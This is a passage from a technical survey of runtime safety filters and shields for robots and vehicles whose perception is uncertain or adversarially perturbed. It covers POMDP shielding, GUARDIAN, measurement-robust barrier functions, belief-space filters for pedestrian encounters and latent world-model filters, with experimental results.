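Alpha is zero at every decision if the model is correct, so even over a long run the only remaining risk is that the model is wrong.

Carr and colleagues show that if the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the model must include every transition that can occur. Extra transitions don't make the shield unsafe, but they enlarge the belief support, so the shield refuses more actions. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because the only route to the goal in the model might depend on an extra one. Both results assume that the model of the observations is correct. If the window can give a wrong reading but the model excludes that possibility, the shield may let the robot move into the obstacle. If the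 designer includes even a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong reading in the model, the shield again has no action it can allow.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured how much this matters when observations are unreliable. They ran Carr and colleagues' shield 200 times on each of three tasks:

| Task | Safe | Stuck | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
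| Balancing a pole on a cart | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Obstacle, with 50 states and 3 observations | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Taxiing an aircraft with a neural network estimating its position | 0% | 91% | 9% |

In the pole task, the observations almost identify the state. In the taxiing task, the network confuses so many positions that no belief support is winning. A fourth task, a version of Refuel that hides the signs of danger, has too many belief supports to compute the shield.

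A zero-risk shield with a correct model should never fail. Scarbro and Mangal don't explain the failures, but they computed the shield from estimated observation probabilities and drew the actual probabilities from a range around those estimates, so some observations that the shield's model ruled out may have occurred.

The shield treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001. On the taxiing task, a shield that also tracked probabilities let 53% of runs finish safely, but 25.5% failed. The experiments had no separate fallback, so a run ended when the shield allowed no action, whereas a real aircraft might be able to stop.

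Better sensing can help a shield find safe moves while keeping the zero-risk rule. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested several agents that share a grid and see only the cells around them. With a narrow view and many obstacles, the shield sometimes found no safe combination of moves. This quickly became rarer as the agents' field of view grew.

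## Camera-based control when the image may be tampered with

A shield for a grid world can list the cells a robot might be in, but an aircraft on a runway can have infinitely many positions and headings. If a neural network estimates these from a camera image, an attacker who alters the image slightly can shift the estimate and steer the aircraft off the runway. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a gate for this situation. The gate replaces the list with a box that must contain the true state, and admits a command only if it is safe everywhere in the box.

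### From an altered image to an admission set

GUARDIAN assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. At every step, the gate goes through four stages:

1. It takes the image it received and considers every image the camera might really have recorded, which means every image within the assumed amount at each pixel.
2. It computes upper and lower bounds on the estimates that the network could give for any of those images. It can't try them all, so it uses neural-network verification, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions. The extremes of a linear function are easy to find.
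3. It widens these bounds by the largest error the network makes on untampered images. This gives a box B of possible states.
4. It computes the worst-case value of the proposed command u,

W(u) = min V(f(s, u, d)) over all states s in B and all disturbances d

and admits the command if W(u) is zero or more.

Here f gives the next state, and V is the Hamilton-Jacobi value, which is negative where no controller can guarantee safety. The commands that pass belong to the box's common admissible set.

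Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 6 m left of the centreline, verification gives a range of 5 to 7.5 m, and the network's error is at most 0.5 m. The box of possible positions then runs from 4.5 to 8 m. If the runway edge is 10 m from the centreline, a command has to be safe even if the aircraft is only 2 m from the edge.

Rober and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway of that width. The network's input images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and could change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 2% if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Starting from the same place, the aircraft left the runway without the gate and stayed on it with the gate. Each decision took about 0.032 s of the 0.1 s available.

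They also simulated 100,000 runs from other states in the initial box, and none left the runway. But whenever a simulated state fell outside the current box, the program moved it back in. These runs therefore support the claim that the gate's commands are safe if the box contains the true state, but they can't show how often it does.

A second test used a robot that estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack pulled the estimate towards the centre of a 10 m square, so the robot drifted outwards. With an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which treated the estimate as correct, the robot left the square in some runs. GUARDIAN kept it inside in every run and took only 0.0042 s per decision, because the network was smaller, but it made the robot take a detour where the landmarks gave poor information. In one layout, most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, so they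 gave little information about the robot's position across it. The boxes were larger there, and the gate turned the robot back earlier.

Recomputing the box each time means the filter need not assume the worst error everywhere. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.39 near the lower safety limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. GUARDIAN let the system get close to the upper limit but held it back from the lower one, while a filter that assumed the maximum error throughout held it back from both.

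### When no command passes

On one stretch of the runway, the box grew until part of it lay outside the safe set. GUARDIAN then applied the command with the highest worst-case value, which was full right rudder.

Full right rudder can be safe even if W(u) is negative for every command. The true state is still safe, so some rudder angle would keep it safe, although the gate can't determine which. If turning further right helps in every endangered state in the box, full right rudder is at least as good as that unknown angle. Its W(u) is then negative because of a state in the box other than the aircraft's true state.

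The argument holds only if there is a single command variable and one direction that is good for all the endangered states. Engineers can check part of this before deployment, but the gate has to check during operation that the box is small enough. Full rudder is the fallback, and these conditions are part of its certificate.

The conditions fail when a robot has to get round a post. If the robot may be on either side of the line through the post, swerving left helps in some possible states and causes a collision in others. Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated this in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, using a post 0.25 m in radius and position errors of up to 0.5 m. With GUARDIAN, some robots hit the post and many others were stuck in front of it until time ran out. GUARDIAN also needs V on a grid, so they couldn't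 run it on a drone with 12 state variables.

### Adding up the risks

GUARDIAN's guarantee holds if its error bounds are correct. Many estimators provide only bounds that hold with some probability, and Wan and colleagues show how to turn such bounds into a probabilistic guarantee for the whole run.

They start from a *confidence tube*, a sequence of state sets that contains the true state at every step with a stated probability. Suppose the true state is in the current set C and the admission set lies inside the common admissible set of C. Every admitted action is viable in all the states in C, and the true state is one of them, so the admission set is sound. It can only be unsound if the tube has missed the true state or the gate has computed the set wrongly. With the certificate for the fallback, this gives

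probability of a violation ≤ tube risk + computation risk + certificate risk

The tube risk is the probability that the tube misses the true state at least once during the run. The computation risk is the sum, over all decisions, of the probability that the gate admits an action outside the common admissible set. The certificate risk is the residual risk from the earlier horizon bound.

The computation risk is zero if the gate uses a fixed calculation that provably admits only actions in the common admissible set. Engineers can prove this once, before deployment, because the calculation involves no chance. A gate that tests actions with random simulations adds risk with every decision. Removing the randomness isn't enough to eliminate the risk, because a program that always tests the same hundred states in the box and takes the worst result may miss the dangerous state every time.

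The tube risk is easy to underestimate. If a state has 13 variables, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 13 intervals are right is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. The resulting box therefore misses the true state nearly half the time. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the variables, and it works whether or not the errors are independent. For Gaussian errors, each interval must then extend 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 47% wider.

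If a set has 95% coverage at each step, its 5% risk is added to the sum at every decision. If the 95% coverage is *time-uniform*, it holds over the whole run, so the risk is added only once.

A safety guarantee for each instant is weaker than one for a whole run. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) computes the Hamilton-Jacobi value over the estimate and its uncertainty together, so that the gate can allow for how the uncertainty will change as the robot moves. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with a filter that trusted the estimate. The guarantee covers each instant separately, and Paudel and Borquez state that they don't establish one for whole runs. If 20 runs each stray off the runway briefly at different times, at least 95% of them are safe at any instant, even though all 20 violate the requirement.

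A tube also has to remain valid whatever the generator does. Bounds on the noise meet this condition automatically. If a distance sensor is never wrong by more than 1 m, that bound holds no matter which controller chose the car's speed. A statistical tube meets the condition only if its proof depends on the noise alone, so conformal calibration on one controller's runs is not enough, as Wan and colleagues point out. GUARDIAN mixes the two kinds of bound. Its pixel limit is an assumption about the attacker, while its bound on the network's own error comes from calibration after training. If that calibration rests on sampled images, the chance that it is wrong should be included in the tube risk.

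### Carrying the set forward

GUARDIAN builds each box from the latest measurements. *Set-valued state estimation* also uses the previous set of possible states. It moves that set forward in time with the model of the machine, then removes every state inconsistent with the new measurement. Wan and colleagues trace the method to a 1971 paper by Bertsekas and Rhodes, and *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers current methods derived from it.

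Suppose the braking car is on a road known to be wet, and its distance sensor is accurate to within 1 m. The sensor reads 25.8 m, so the obstacle is between 24.8 and 26.8 m away. Coasting is safe only if the obstacle is at least 25 m away, so on this reading alone the gate has to refuse it. But half a second earlier the sensor read 31.2 m, and the car has since coasted exactly 5 m, which puts the distance between 25.2 and 27.2 m. Combining the two ranges narrows the distance to between 25.2 and 26.8 m, so the gate can admit coasting without reducing safety.

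With several variables, the sets take awkward shapes. They are often represented by a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape made from a centre point and a list of line segments. Every measurement adds segments, so a small computer soon has to replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. The replacement always keeps the true state, but it also adds states the machine can't be in.

Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, measured what the extra states cost. They monitored a simulated five-jointed robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region. Their monitor raises alarms and doesn't choose commands, but a false alarm is the counterpart of a needless refusal. With the best single simplification method, it raised false alarms on 29.7% of the safe events. When the program chose among four methods at each step by predicting their effect on later sets,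 the rate fell to about 1.8%. Small neural networks trained to imitate those choices kept the rate near 2% and ran fast enough on a Raspberry Pi 5. Since all four methods are sound, a bad choice by the networks can only cause more false alarms. (The comparison was with a monitor that never simplified its zonotopes, so the figures leave out false alarms caused by the sensor noise itself.)

Observations can also update a probability of safety. Feng, An and Xu (2026), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, use one barrier function to find an upper limit p on the probability that the observations so far occur and a violation follows, and a second to find a lower limit q on the probability of the observations alone. Given those observations, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − p/q. If p is 0.02 and q is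 0.1, this probability is at least 80%.

After five new observations, this figure rose from 0.436 to 0.873 on one test system and fell from 0.704 to 0.124 on another. The updates took between 0.2 and 6 seconds, too slow for a gate that decides several times a second. The calculation also assumes a known, fixed controller, so the result doesn't apply to a new generator. An operator could use the calculation to decide when to end a mission, but it doesn't produce an admission set.

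### Tightening the barrier condition

Gates based on control barrier functions usually handle uncertainty with a safety margin. A *measurement-robust* barrier function, an idea from *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), evaluates the usual inequality at the estimated state and makes it stricter in proportion to the largest possible error e:

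dh/dt ≥ −r·h + e·(k₁ + k₂·|u|)

The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how fast the terms of the inequality can change with the state. For the spacecraft 8 m from an object and closing at 3 m/s, the ordinary condition with r = 1 allowed an acceleration of 0.17 m/s². If the distance could be wrong by 0.5 m, the craft must not accelerate at all. With a possible error of 1 m, it has to brake at 0.17 m/s², and beyond 3.5 m not even full braking satisfies the condition.

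In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a Segway that used a camera to estimate its position as it drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross. They chose an error bound of 0.4 m after comparing the camera with a motion-capture system, and ran the gate 250 times a second. With an ordinary filter, the real Segway crossed the line while its estimated position stayed behind it, whereas with the robust filter both stayed behind. They obtained some of the constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest change they found, which could miss a steeper one elsewhere.

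The margin can also rule out every command when a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example in which the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The measurement-robust condition has no solution, but u = 2 satisfies the ordinary inequality at every possible state. This command counteracts the system's own dangerous motion at 1.05, and although it does harm at 0.95, the inequality has enough slack there to allow it. The measurement-robust condition adds the worst case of the motion to the worst case of the command's effect, as if both occurred at the same state. Tan and colleagues instead enforce the inequality over the whole set of possible states, so the motion at each state is paired with the command's effect at that state.

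Other filters use a margin that doesn't need the error bound in advance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) introduced these robust barrier functions, but someone has to tune them. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the margin while the robot runs. They tested this on a tracked robot that could fall off a raised platform. With no margin, the robot fell off after 24 seconds. With a fixed margin, it stayed on but spent 35.8 seconds away from its planned path, compared with 16.6 seconds with the adjusted margin. Their error bound was a 95% interval from the robot's own position estimator, applied 50 times a second. If that means a 5% risk per decision, the summed bound would reach 100% in 0.4 seconds, so the experiment shows good performance but provides no guarantee for the whole run.

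In their obstacle study, Rober and colleagues compared several of these filters and two of their own on the simulated 12-variable drone. One of the new filters takes the worst case for the drone's own motion but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimated state, so it doesn't freeze in front of an obstacle. The other uses a neural network to learn a smaller margin from the first filter. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per filter with large estimation errors.

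| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Margin adjusted online | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Whole set of possible states | 0% | 2% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Enforcing the condition over the whole set reduced usefulness only slightly here. The drones that arrived took 4.68 seconds on average, against 4.56 with the learned margin. Computing time is a larger obstacle than this delay.

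The learned margin has no guarantee, and the worst-case-for-motion filter has one only when an extra check on the chosen command succeeds. On a real four-legged robot that misjudged its own position, the learned margin prevented collisions in all ten trials, while an ordinary barrier function failed in three. With only ten trials, the learned margin's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

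### If the error bound is wrong

Each of these experiments used an error bound chosen with the expected errors in mind. For the four-legged robot, the bound covered both the drift seen in earlier runs, which was up to 18% of the distance travelled, and a 15 cm offset that the experimenters had added themselves.

Suppose the car's distance sensor is off by 2 m when the gate allows for an error of only 1 m. On the wet road the sensor reads 26.2 m, the gate calculates that at least 25.2 m remain, and the car coasts. The gate's calculation is correct for the error it allows, but the true distance is 24.2 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

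Carrying the set of possible states forward sometimes exposes the mistake. If the earlier reading, carried forward, implies a distance between 25.2 and 27.2 m and the new one implies 22.5 to 24.5 m, no state fits both. At least one assumption is false, and the gate should hand control to the fallback. But if a sensor always reads 2 m too far, its readings agree with one another, so the gate can't detect the error by comparing them.

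The robust barrier functions fail more gradually. When the error exceeds what the margin covers, Daş and colleagues can still guarantee that the system stays within a larger set around the original safe one, so a slightly excessive error causes only a limited violation. This helps only if the designer has left some space beyond the boundary, so it doesn't help when the boundary is the edge of a platform.

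GUARDIAN's doubtful assumption is that each pixel can change only by a limited amount. This fits an attacker who adds faint noise to the whole image. But a strip of tape on the lens changes a few pixels completely, so the real image may lie outside the set that the gate considers. A limit high enough to include the tape would let every pixel take almost any value, and the box would then cover nearly every position the network can report.

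## A car and a pedestrian whose intention is unknown

A car approaching someone at the roadside may be able to measure their exact position without knowing what they will do next. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated such an encounter in *Deception Game*. The car does not know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine points along the edge of the road they are heading for.

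The first fact matters because it determines how fast the person can cross. In the simulation, a pedestrian can cross the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider can cross at up to 8 m/s but only in one direction. Someone 8 m from the car's path could be in it after four seconds on foot or one second on a Segway. A gate that never gets this information has to allow for the one-second case, so it often stops the car for people who are walking.

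Hu and colleagues designed a gate that narrows down the pedestrian's possible intentions as the car tracks how the person moves. Hu calls this gate a *belief-space safety filter* and in 2026 worked out how to verify it.

### Adding the belief to the state

The car's *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each type of person and one for each destination. After every observation, the car multiplies each probability by how likely the observed movement is under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the two types, pedestrian and rider, each start at 0.5, and the person makes two movements that are each three times as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider. The probability of a rider falls to 0.25 after the first movement and to 0.1 after the second.

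The filter drops any hypothesis whose probability is below a cut-off, 0.2 for the two types, so it stops guarding against a rider after the second movement. The range of crossing speeds it has to allow for then shrinks from 10 m/s (8 one way and 2 the other) to 4 m/s. If the person next makes a movement five times as likely from a rider as from the other type, the probability of a rider rises to about 0.36, and the filter allows for 8 m/s again.

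Because the car can reconsider hypotheses it has dropped, it can recover from a bad first guess. In one simulated run, it started with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each of the eight other destinations, which put those eight below the cut-off of 0.05. The person crossed anyway and later turned back abruptly. The car corrected its belief both times and got past safely. From the same start, a controller that permanently discarded unlikely hypotheses hit the person, as did one that planned only for the most likely hypothesis. A controller that guarded against every possibility stopped and ran out of time.

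The filter applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the physical state x and the belief b together. The value equation becomes

V(x, b) = min { l(x), max over u of min over m of V(x′, b′) }

Here l(x) is the present safety margin, u is the car's command, m is the person's move, and x′ and b′ are the next state and belief. The inner minimum covers only moves that are possible under at least one hypothesis the filter has not dropped. Each move changes both the person's position and the car's belief, so the equation allows for a person who moves to mislead the car.

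At run time, the filter works as a switching gate with a learned fallback.

If V is exact, the car can stay safe starting from any state where V is zero or more, provided the person never makes a move that is possible only under hypotheses the filter has dropped. Hu and colleagues call this condition the *inference hypothesis*. With a cut-off of zero, the filter would never drop a hypothesis and would behave like an ordinary filter that ignores beliefs.

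### Acting now on what the car will learn later

An ordinary filter assumes that the car will gain no information about the person during the encounter. Under this assumption, the person might turn out to be a rider at any moment, so the car needs a plan that works against a rider throughout.

One simulated run shows the drawback of this assumption. For 4.4 seconds, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements, so the car could not identify the type. The car then turned left. The person, who was trying to cause a collision, moved in the direction that riders in this model can't go, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front. An ordinary filter has no basis for favoring the left turn, because its value function has no variable for what the car has learned.

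Anticipating such information can improve safety as well as usefulness. It gives the car a safe plan from more states, so the filter needs to refuse fewer commands, and the car can escape from some positions where it otherwise could not. Too much caution can itself cause a violation. In a related simulation of a road intersection, a controller that guarded against every possible move of an oncoming car swerved off the road.

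This is consistent with the limit on states that look alike, alpha + beta + delta ≥ 1, because that limit applies to the observations the gate has when it decides. Before the left turn, passing in front was viable if the person was a pedestrian but not if they were a rider, so the car held back. The left turn was acceptable in both cases. Once the person had moved in a direction no rider could take, passing in front no longer carried the risk that the person was a rider.

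Dropping a hypothesis that is merely unlikely is less safe, because a rider can travel at walking pace. Suppose some riders move exactly as pedestrians do until the car commits to passing. Then delta is zero, and a gate that lets the car pass in front of 90% of real pedestrians also lets it pass in front of 90% of these riders, so alpha is at least 0.9 for them. The inference hypothesis avoids this problem by assuming that riders become distinguishable from pedestrians before they use their speed. This amounts to excluding the dangerous state in advance, which is one of the ways of handling ambiguity that Wan and colleagues list. The guarantee therefore depends on that assumption being true.

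### A thousand trials against a deceptive pedestrian

Hu and colleagues first tested a version small enough to solve on a grid, with five variables and a person who could move only along a line. In 1,000 trials, neither the belief-space filter nor the ordinary one failed. The car took 4.73 seconds on average with the belief-space filter and 6.27 seconds with the ordinary one. Trusting only the most likely hypothesis cut the time to 4.49 seconds, but 11% of trials failed. With an accurate value function, then, using the belief improved usefulness without changing safety.

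The full problem has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the pedestrian's position and eleven probabilities. This is far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks instead. One network controlled the car, and another controlled the pedestrian and was trained to make the first one fail.

Hu reports 1,000 trials of this version, counting a collision or leaving the road as a failure. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials with the belief-space filter and in 77.7% with the ordinary one. The reported task completion rates are 99.8% and 37.6%, but these appear to include every trial that ended within the ten-second limit, even in a collision. The 2023 paper gives the same failure rates but counts failures as unfinished, which lowers the completion rates to 94.1% and 15.4%. The table uses this stricter count.

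| How the person behaves | Belief-space filter: failed | Belief-space filter: finished | Ordinary filter: failed | Ordinary filter: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, obeys the inference hypothesis | 5.7% | 94.1% | 22.3% | 15.4% |
| Adversarial, free to break it | 36.4% | 63.6% | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, trained without beliefs | 1.0% | 98.5% | 7.4% | 18.8% |
| Heads for a destination, with some randomness | 0.5% | 99.3% | 5.2% | 45.5% |

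The first row shows the main result. In those trials, whenever the pedestrian's move fell outside the set that the belief-space filter guarded against, the simulator replaced it with one inside the set. This guaranteed that the car's inference was right. When the researchers removed this restriction, the belief-space filter failed in more than a third of trials, over four times as often as the ordinary filter.

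The small version showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. When the pedestrian could make moves belonging to hypotheses with probability as low as 0.05, the belief-space filter failed in 3.3% of trials and the ordinary filter failed in none.

The ordinary filter's failures in the large version need a different explanation, because that filter always guards against both types. An exact version of it would never fail from a state it classified as safe, so the failures must come from errors in the trained networks or from starting positions where failure was already unavoidable. The gain in safety from 77.7% to 94.3% may therefore partly reflect that the belief-space problem was easier to learn, and not only the value of the information.

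Hu also found that the adversarial person learned to keep the car's belief close to uniform. In a representative run, the car's probability that the person was a pedestrian stayed near 0.5. This mainly makes the car cautious, because the filter still guards against both types. The person could deceive the car more dangerously by acting like a pedestrian until the filter stops guarding against a rider, and then riding. The inference hypothesis rules this out in the first row of the table but not in the second.

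### Certifying the filter where inference works

Hu's verification applies Lin and Bansal's test, which counts failures in simulated runs, to the car, the person and the belief together, and it doesn't require the inference hypothesis to hold. The runs lasted ten seconds and started from randomly drawn states with a value of at least 0.1. Of 20,000 runs, 438 failed. This certifies that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe, with a one in 100,000 chance that the test has overstated the rate.

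The pedestrian made a move outside the guarded set in 475 of these runs, and 338 of them (71%) ended in failure. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs (0.5%) failed. Wrong inference was rare but occurred in 77% of the failures.

Raising the required value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%, but also excluded states where the car would have judged the pedestrian's intention correctly.

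Hu instead excludes the states where inference is likely to go wrong. A classifier looks at the starting state and belief and predicts whether the person's moves will stay within the guarded set throughout. Hu trained it on a million simulated starts and tested it on 200,000 others. It flagged 4.67% of those as unreliable and misclassified 0.92%. The *trusted inference region* consists of the states that have a high enough value and that the classifier accepts.

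A new test of 20,000 runs that started in this region produced 107 failures, which certifies 99.21%. The table compares the two tests.

| | All states with a value of at least 0.1 | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The classifier was meant to remove failures caused by wrong inference, and those fell by 237. Other failures also fell, from 100 to 6. States where the car is likely to misjudge the person's intention may also be difficult in other ways, for instance because the car and the person are already close together. Nearly all the remaining failures come from wrong inferences that the classifier missed, so a better classifier or better inference would reduce failures much more than a more accurate value function.

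The classifier makes the filter more useful by lowering the *rejection rate*, the share of encounters in which the car may not use the filter at all. Without the classifier, the designer has to raise the required value to certify the same safety level, which makes the rejection rate much higher. With it, the rate was as low as the share of starts it flagged. Unlike beta, which concerns a single action, the rejection rate concerns a whole encounter. The car checks the region only once, when the encounter begins, and the filter can still override individual commands afterwards.

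If the car rejects an encounter, it can hand control to a human driver or, if one exists, switch to a more cautious filter certified for that state. The ordinary filter in these experiments would need its own certificate to serve as this fallback, and it seldom finished the task.

Even a certified success rate of 99.21% is modest for a car in traffic. It allows failures in up to 0.79% of encounters, so summing the bounds over 100 encounters gives a 79% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure. Real pedestrians rarely try to be hit, so the actual failure rate should be far lower, but the certificate doesn't establish how much lower.

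### One pedestrian and one driver

All these percentages refer to encounters between one trained pedestrian and one car policy, with starting states drawn in one particular way. They also rest on the assumption that the filter's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is doubtful when people react to what a car does. Hu acknowledges both limits and argues that a highly adversarial pedestrian is still a useful test, because less aggressive people should cause fewer failures.

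The 2023 trials partly support this argument, since the belief-space filter failed in only 0.5% of trials with a person who was simply heading somewhere. But the trials also show that a trained adversary isn't necessarily the worst possible one. The ordinary filter failed in 22.3% of trials against the restricted pedestrian and in only 8.1% against the free one. A free pedestrian can make every move that a restricted one can, so the worst free pedestrian must be at least as dangerous as the worst restricted one. The free pedestrian in the experiment had evidently not found the most dangerous behaviour against that filter.

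The classifier learned where this pedestrian tends to defeat the car's inference, so its trusted region might include states where a different adversary could mislead the car. More sophisticated inference can also be misled. In a 200-variable test, the car used a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict another driver's path, and the simulated driver learned to shift those predictions sharply with small changes in its own movements.

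The certificate also depends on the generator. A new generator that drives faster or approaches people more closely before the filter intervenes produces different encounters. Wan and colleagues cite this filter as their example when they warn against calibrating on one controller's runs. Engineers would have to repeat the 20,000 runs after each update and probably retrain the classifier, which may be practical in simulation.

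### Robots unsure of their own position

Other filters apply the same idea to a robot's uncertainty about its own state. Paudel and Borquez, for example, compute a value function over an estimate and its uncertainty. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) use one controller that heads for the goal, a second that changes course to gather information, and a filter that then alters the command as little as possible to keep the robot safe.

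The robot represents its belief as thousands of possible states, called *particles*, which it moves forward with its model and resamples after each measurement. To keep the robot safe with a probability of 99% until the next measurement, the filter sets aside roughly the worst 1% of particles and finds a command that keeps all the others safe. The filter in the pedestrian example also ignores some possibilities, but its cut-off of 0.2 on a hypothesis does not limit the chance of a collision, whereas the share of particles ignored here is tied directly to a stated risk.

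In one simulated task, the robot could measure only its distance from an antenna, and it had to move away from the goal to find out where it was. The table gives the results of 100 runs for each combination.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| With the filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
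| With both | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The filter alone kept the robot safe but usually left it stuck, because the robot's position was so uncertain that no route to the goal passed the check. Information gathering alone took the robot through the forbidden area. With both, the robot reached the goal nearly every time and was as safe as with the filter alone. This is clearer evidence than the pedestrian trials that information can make a filter more useful without making it less safe, because the second and fourth rows differ only in information gathering.

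The two goals can still conflict. In another task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. After one bump, the particles split into separate groups. The filter blocked the direct route because it would have taken one group through the forbidden area, so the robot stood still until Vahs and colleagues added a rule that chose the most informative direction whenever learning had stalled for a second. The rule worked in that case, but they don't prove that it always works.

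Their guarantee covers a whole run, but it weakens with every measurement. If each interval between measurements is safe with probability 0.99, the bound for M intervals is 0.99 to the power M. In the bumping task, they had to lower the per-interval probability to 0.9 because the robot would not have moved with a stricter filter. At five measurements a second for ten seconds, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In the simulations, the robot stayed safe in up to 97% of runs, far more than the bound guarantees.

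The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, that a suitable command always exists, and that a new measurement never suddenly makes the belief unsafe. The first assumption holds only approximately with a finite number of particles. But the method is fast enough for real hardware. On a floating platform that imitates weightlessness, the filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles while the robot navigated by bumping into walls.

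Unlike the pedestrian, the walls and the sensor noise don't adapt to deceive the robot. If the noise model is right, the belief remains correct for any generator with access only to the sensor readings. Wan and colleagues also allow the generator access to the true state. It could then choose commands according to whether the robot's true state was among the particles the filter had set aside, and the belief would not account for this.

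## A robot that cannot see heat or contents

The designers of the filters in the last section listed in advance what might be uncertain, such as the type of pedestrian or the robot's own position. A robot that learns its model of the world from camera images has no such list. If the images don't show something that matters for safety, the model may have no variable for it. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests how a safety filter behaves in this situation, using two tasks. In one, a robot arm heats wax that must not get too hot. In the other, it tilts an opaque bottle that may or may not contain rice. A colour camera shows neither the temperature nor the contents.

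### A safety filter inside a learned model

A *latent world model* is a group of neural networks that learns from recordings how a robot's actions change its sensor readings. An encoder compresses recent images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, which had 544 entries in the wax task. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A decoder turns latent states back into images, and training penalises any difference from the real images, so the latent state has to keep much of the information in those images. A classifier l(z), trained on labelled recordings, is positive if the latent state z looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure.

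The safety filter applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to latent states:

V(z) = (1 − g)·l(z) + g·min { l(z), max over u of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted latent state after action u, and g is a discount factor just below one, which gives the equation a single solution. As g approaches one, the equation becomes the one that the grid methods solve. No grid can cover 544 variables, so reinforcement learning estimates V from short runs generated by the world model. The gate and the fallback then use V as they would a grid solution, except that the gate's threshold is slightly above zero.

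This method doesn't require equations for things that are hard to model, such as a bag whose contents might spill. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a robot lifting such a bag. Changing the robot's actions as little as possible, instead of switching to the fallback, raised the share of safely completed lifts from 38% to 80%.

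In a Simplex design, engineers certify the fallback separately, but here the gate and the fallback depend on the same learned latent state, so information missing from that state can make both unreliable. The usual training method also assumes that failures are visible. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the observation alone shows whether the system has failed, and *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that mark only visible failures.

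### Unsafe now, or about to be

Kim and colleagues distinguish two problems caused by hidden quantities. With an *estimation gap*, the latent state doesn't show whether the system is unsafe now. For example, wax just above its temperature limit can look the same as wax just below it. With a *prediction gap*, the model can detect a failure once it has happened but can't predict it. Rice spilled on a table is easy to see, but an image of an upright opaque bottle doesn't show whether tilting the bottle will spill any.

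A simulated vehicle on a hot plate shows how an estimation gap can make a fallback unsafe. The vehicle starts cool and at rest, and it burns if it stays too long. The colour images show the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. A filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it burns without the camera showing it. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off before it burned.

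### Heating wax

In the hardware version, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could move it only up or down. The generator kept the pan still, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs with a person operating the arm. They labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 77 °C. They then tested three filters 20 times each.

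| Camera images in use | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Its lift rate was clearly lower than the others', even with so few trials: its 95% confidence interval is 4% to 39%, and each of theirs is 80% to 100%.

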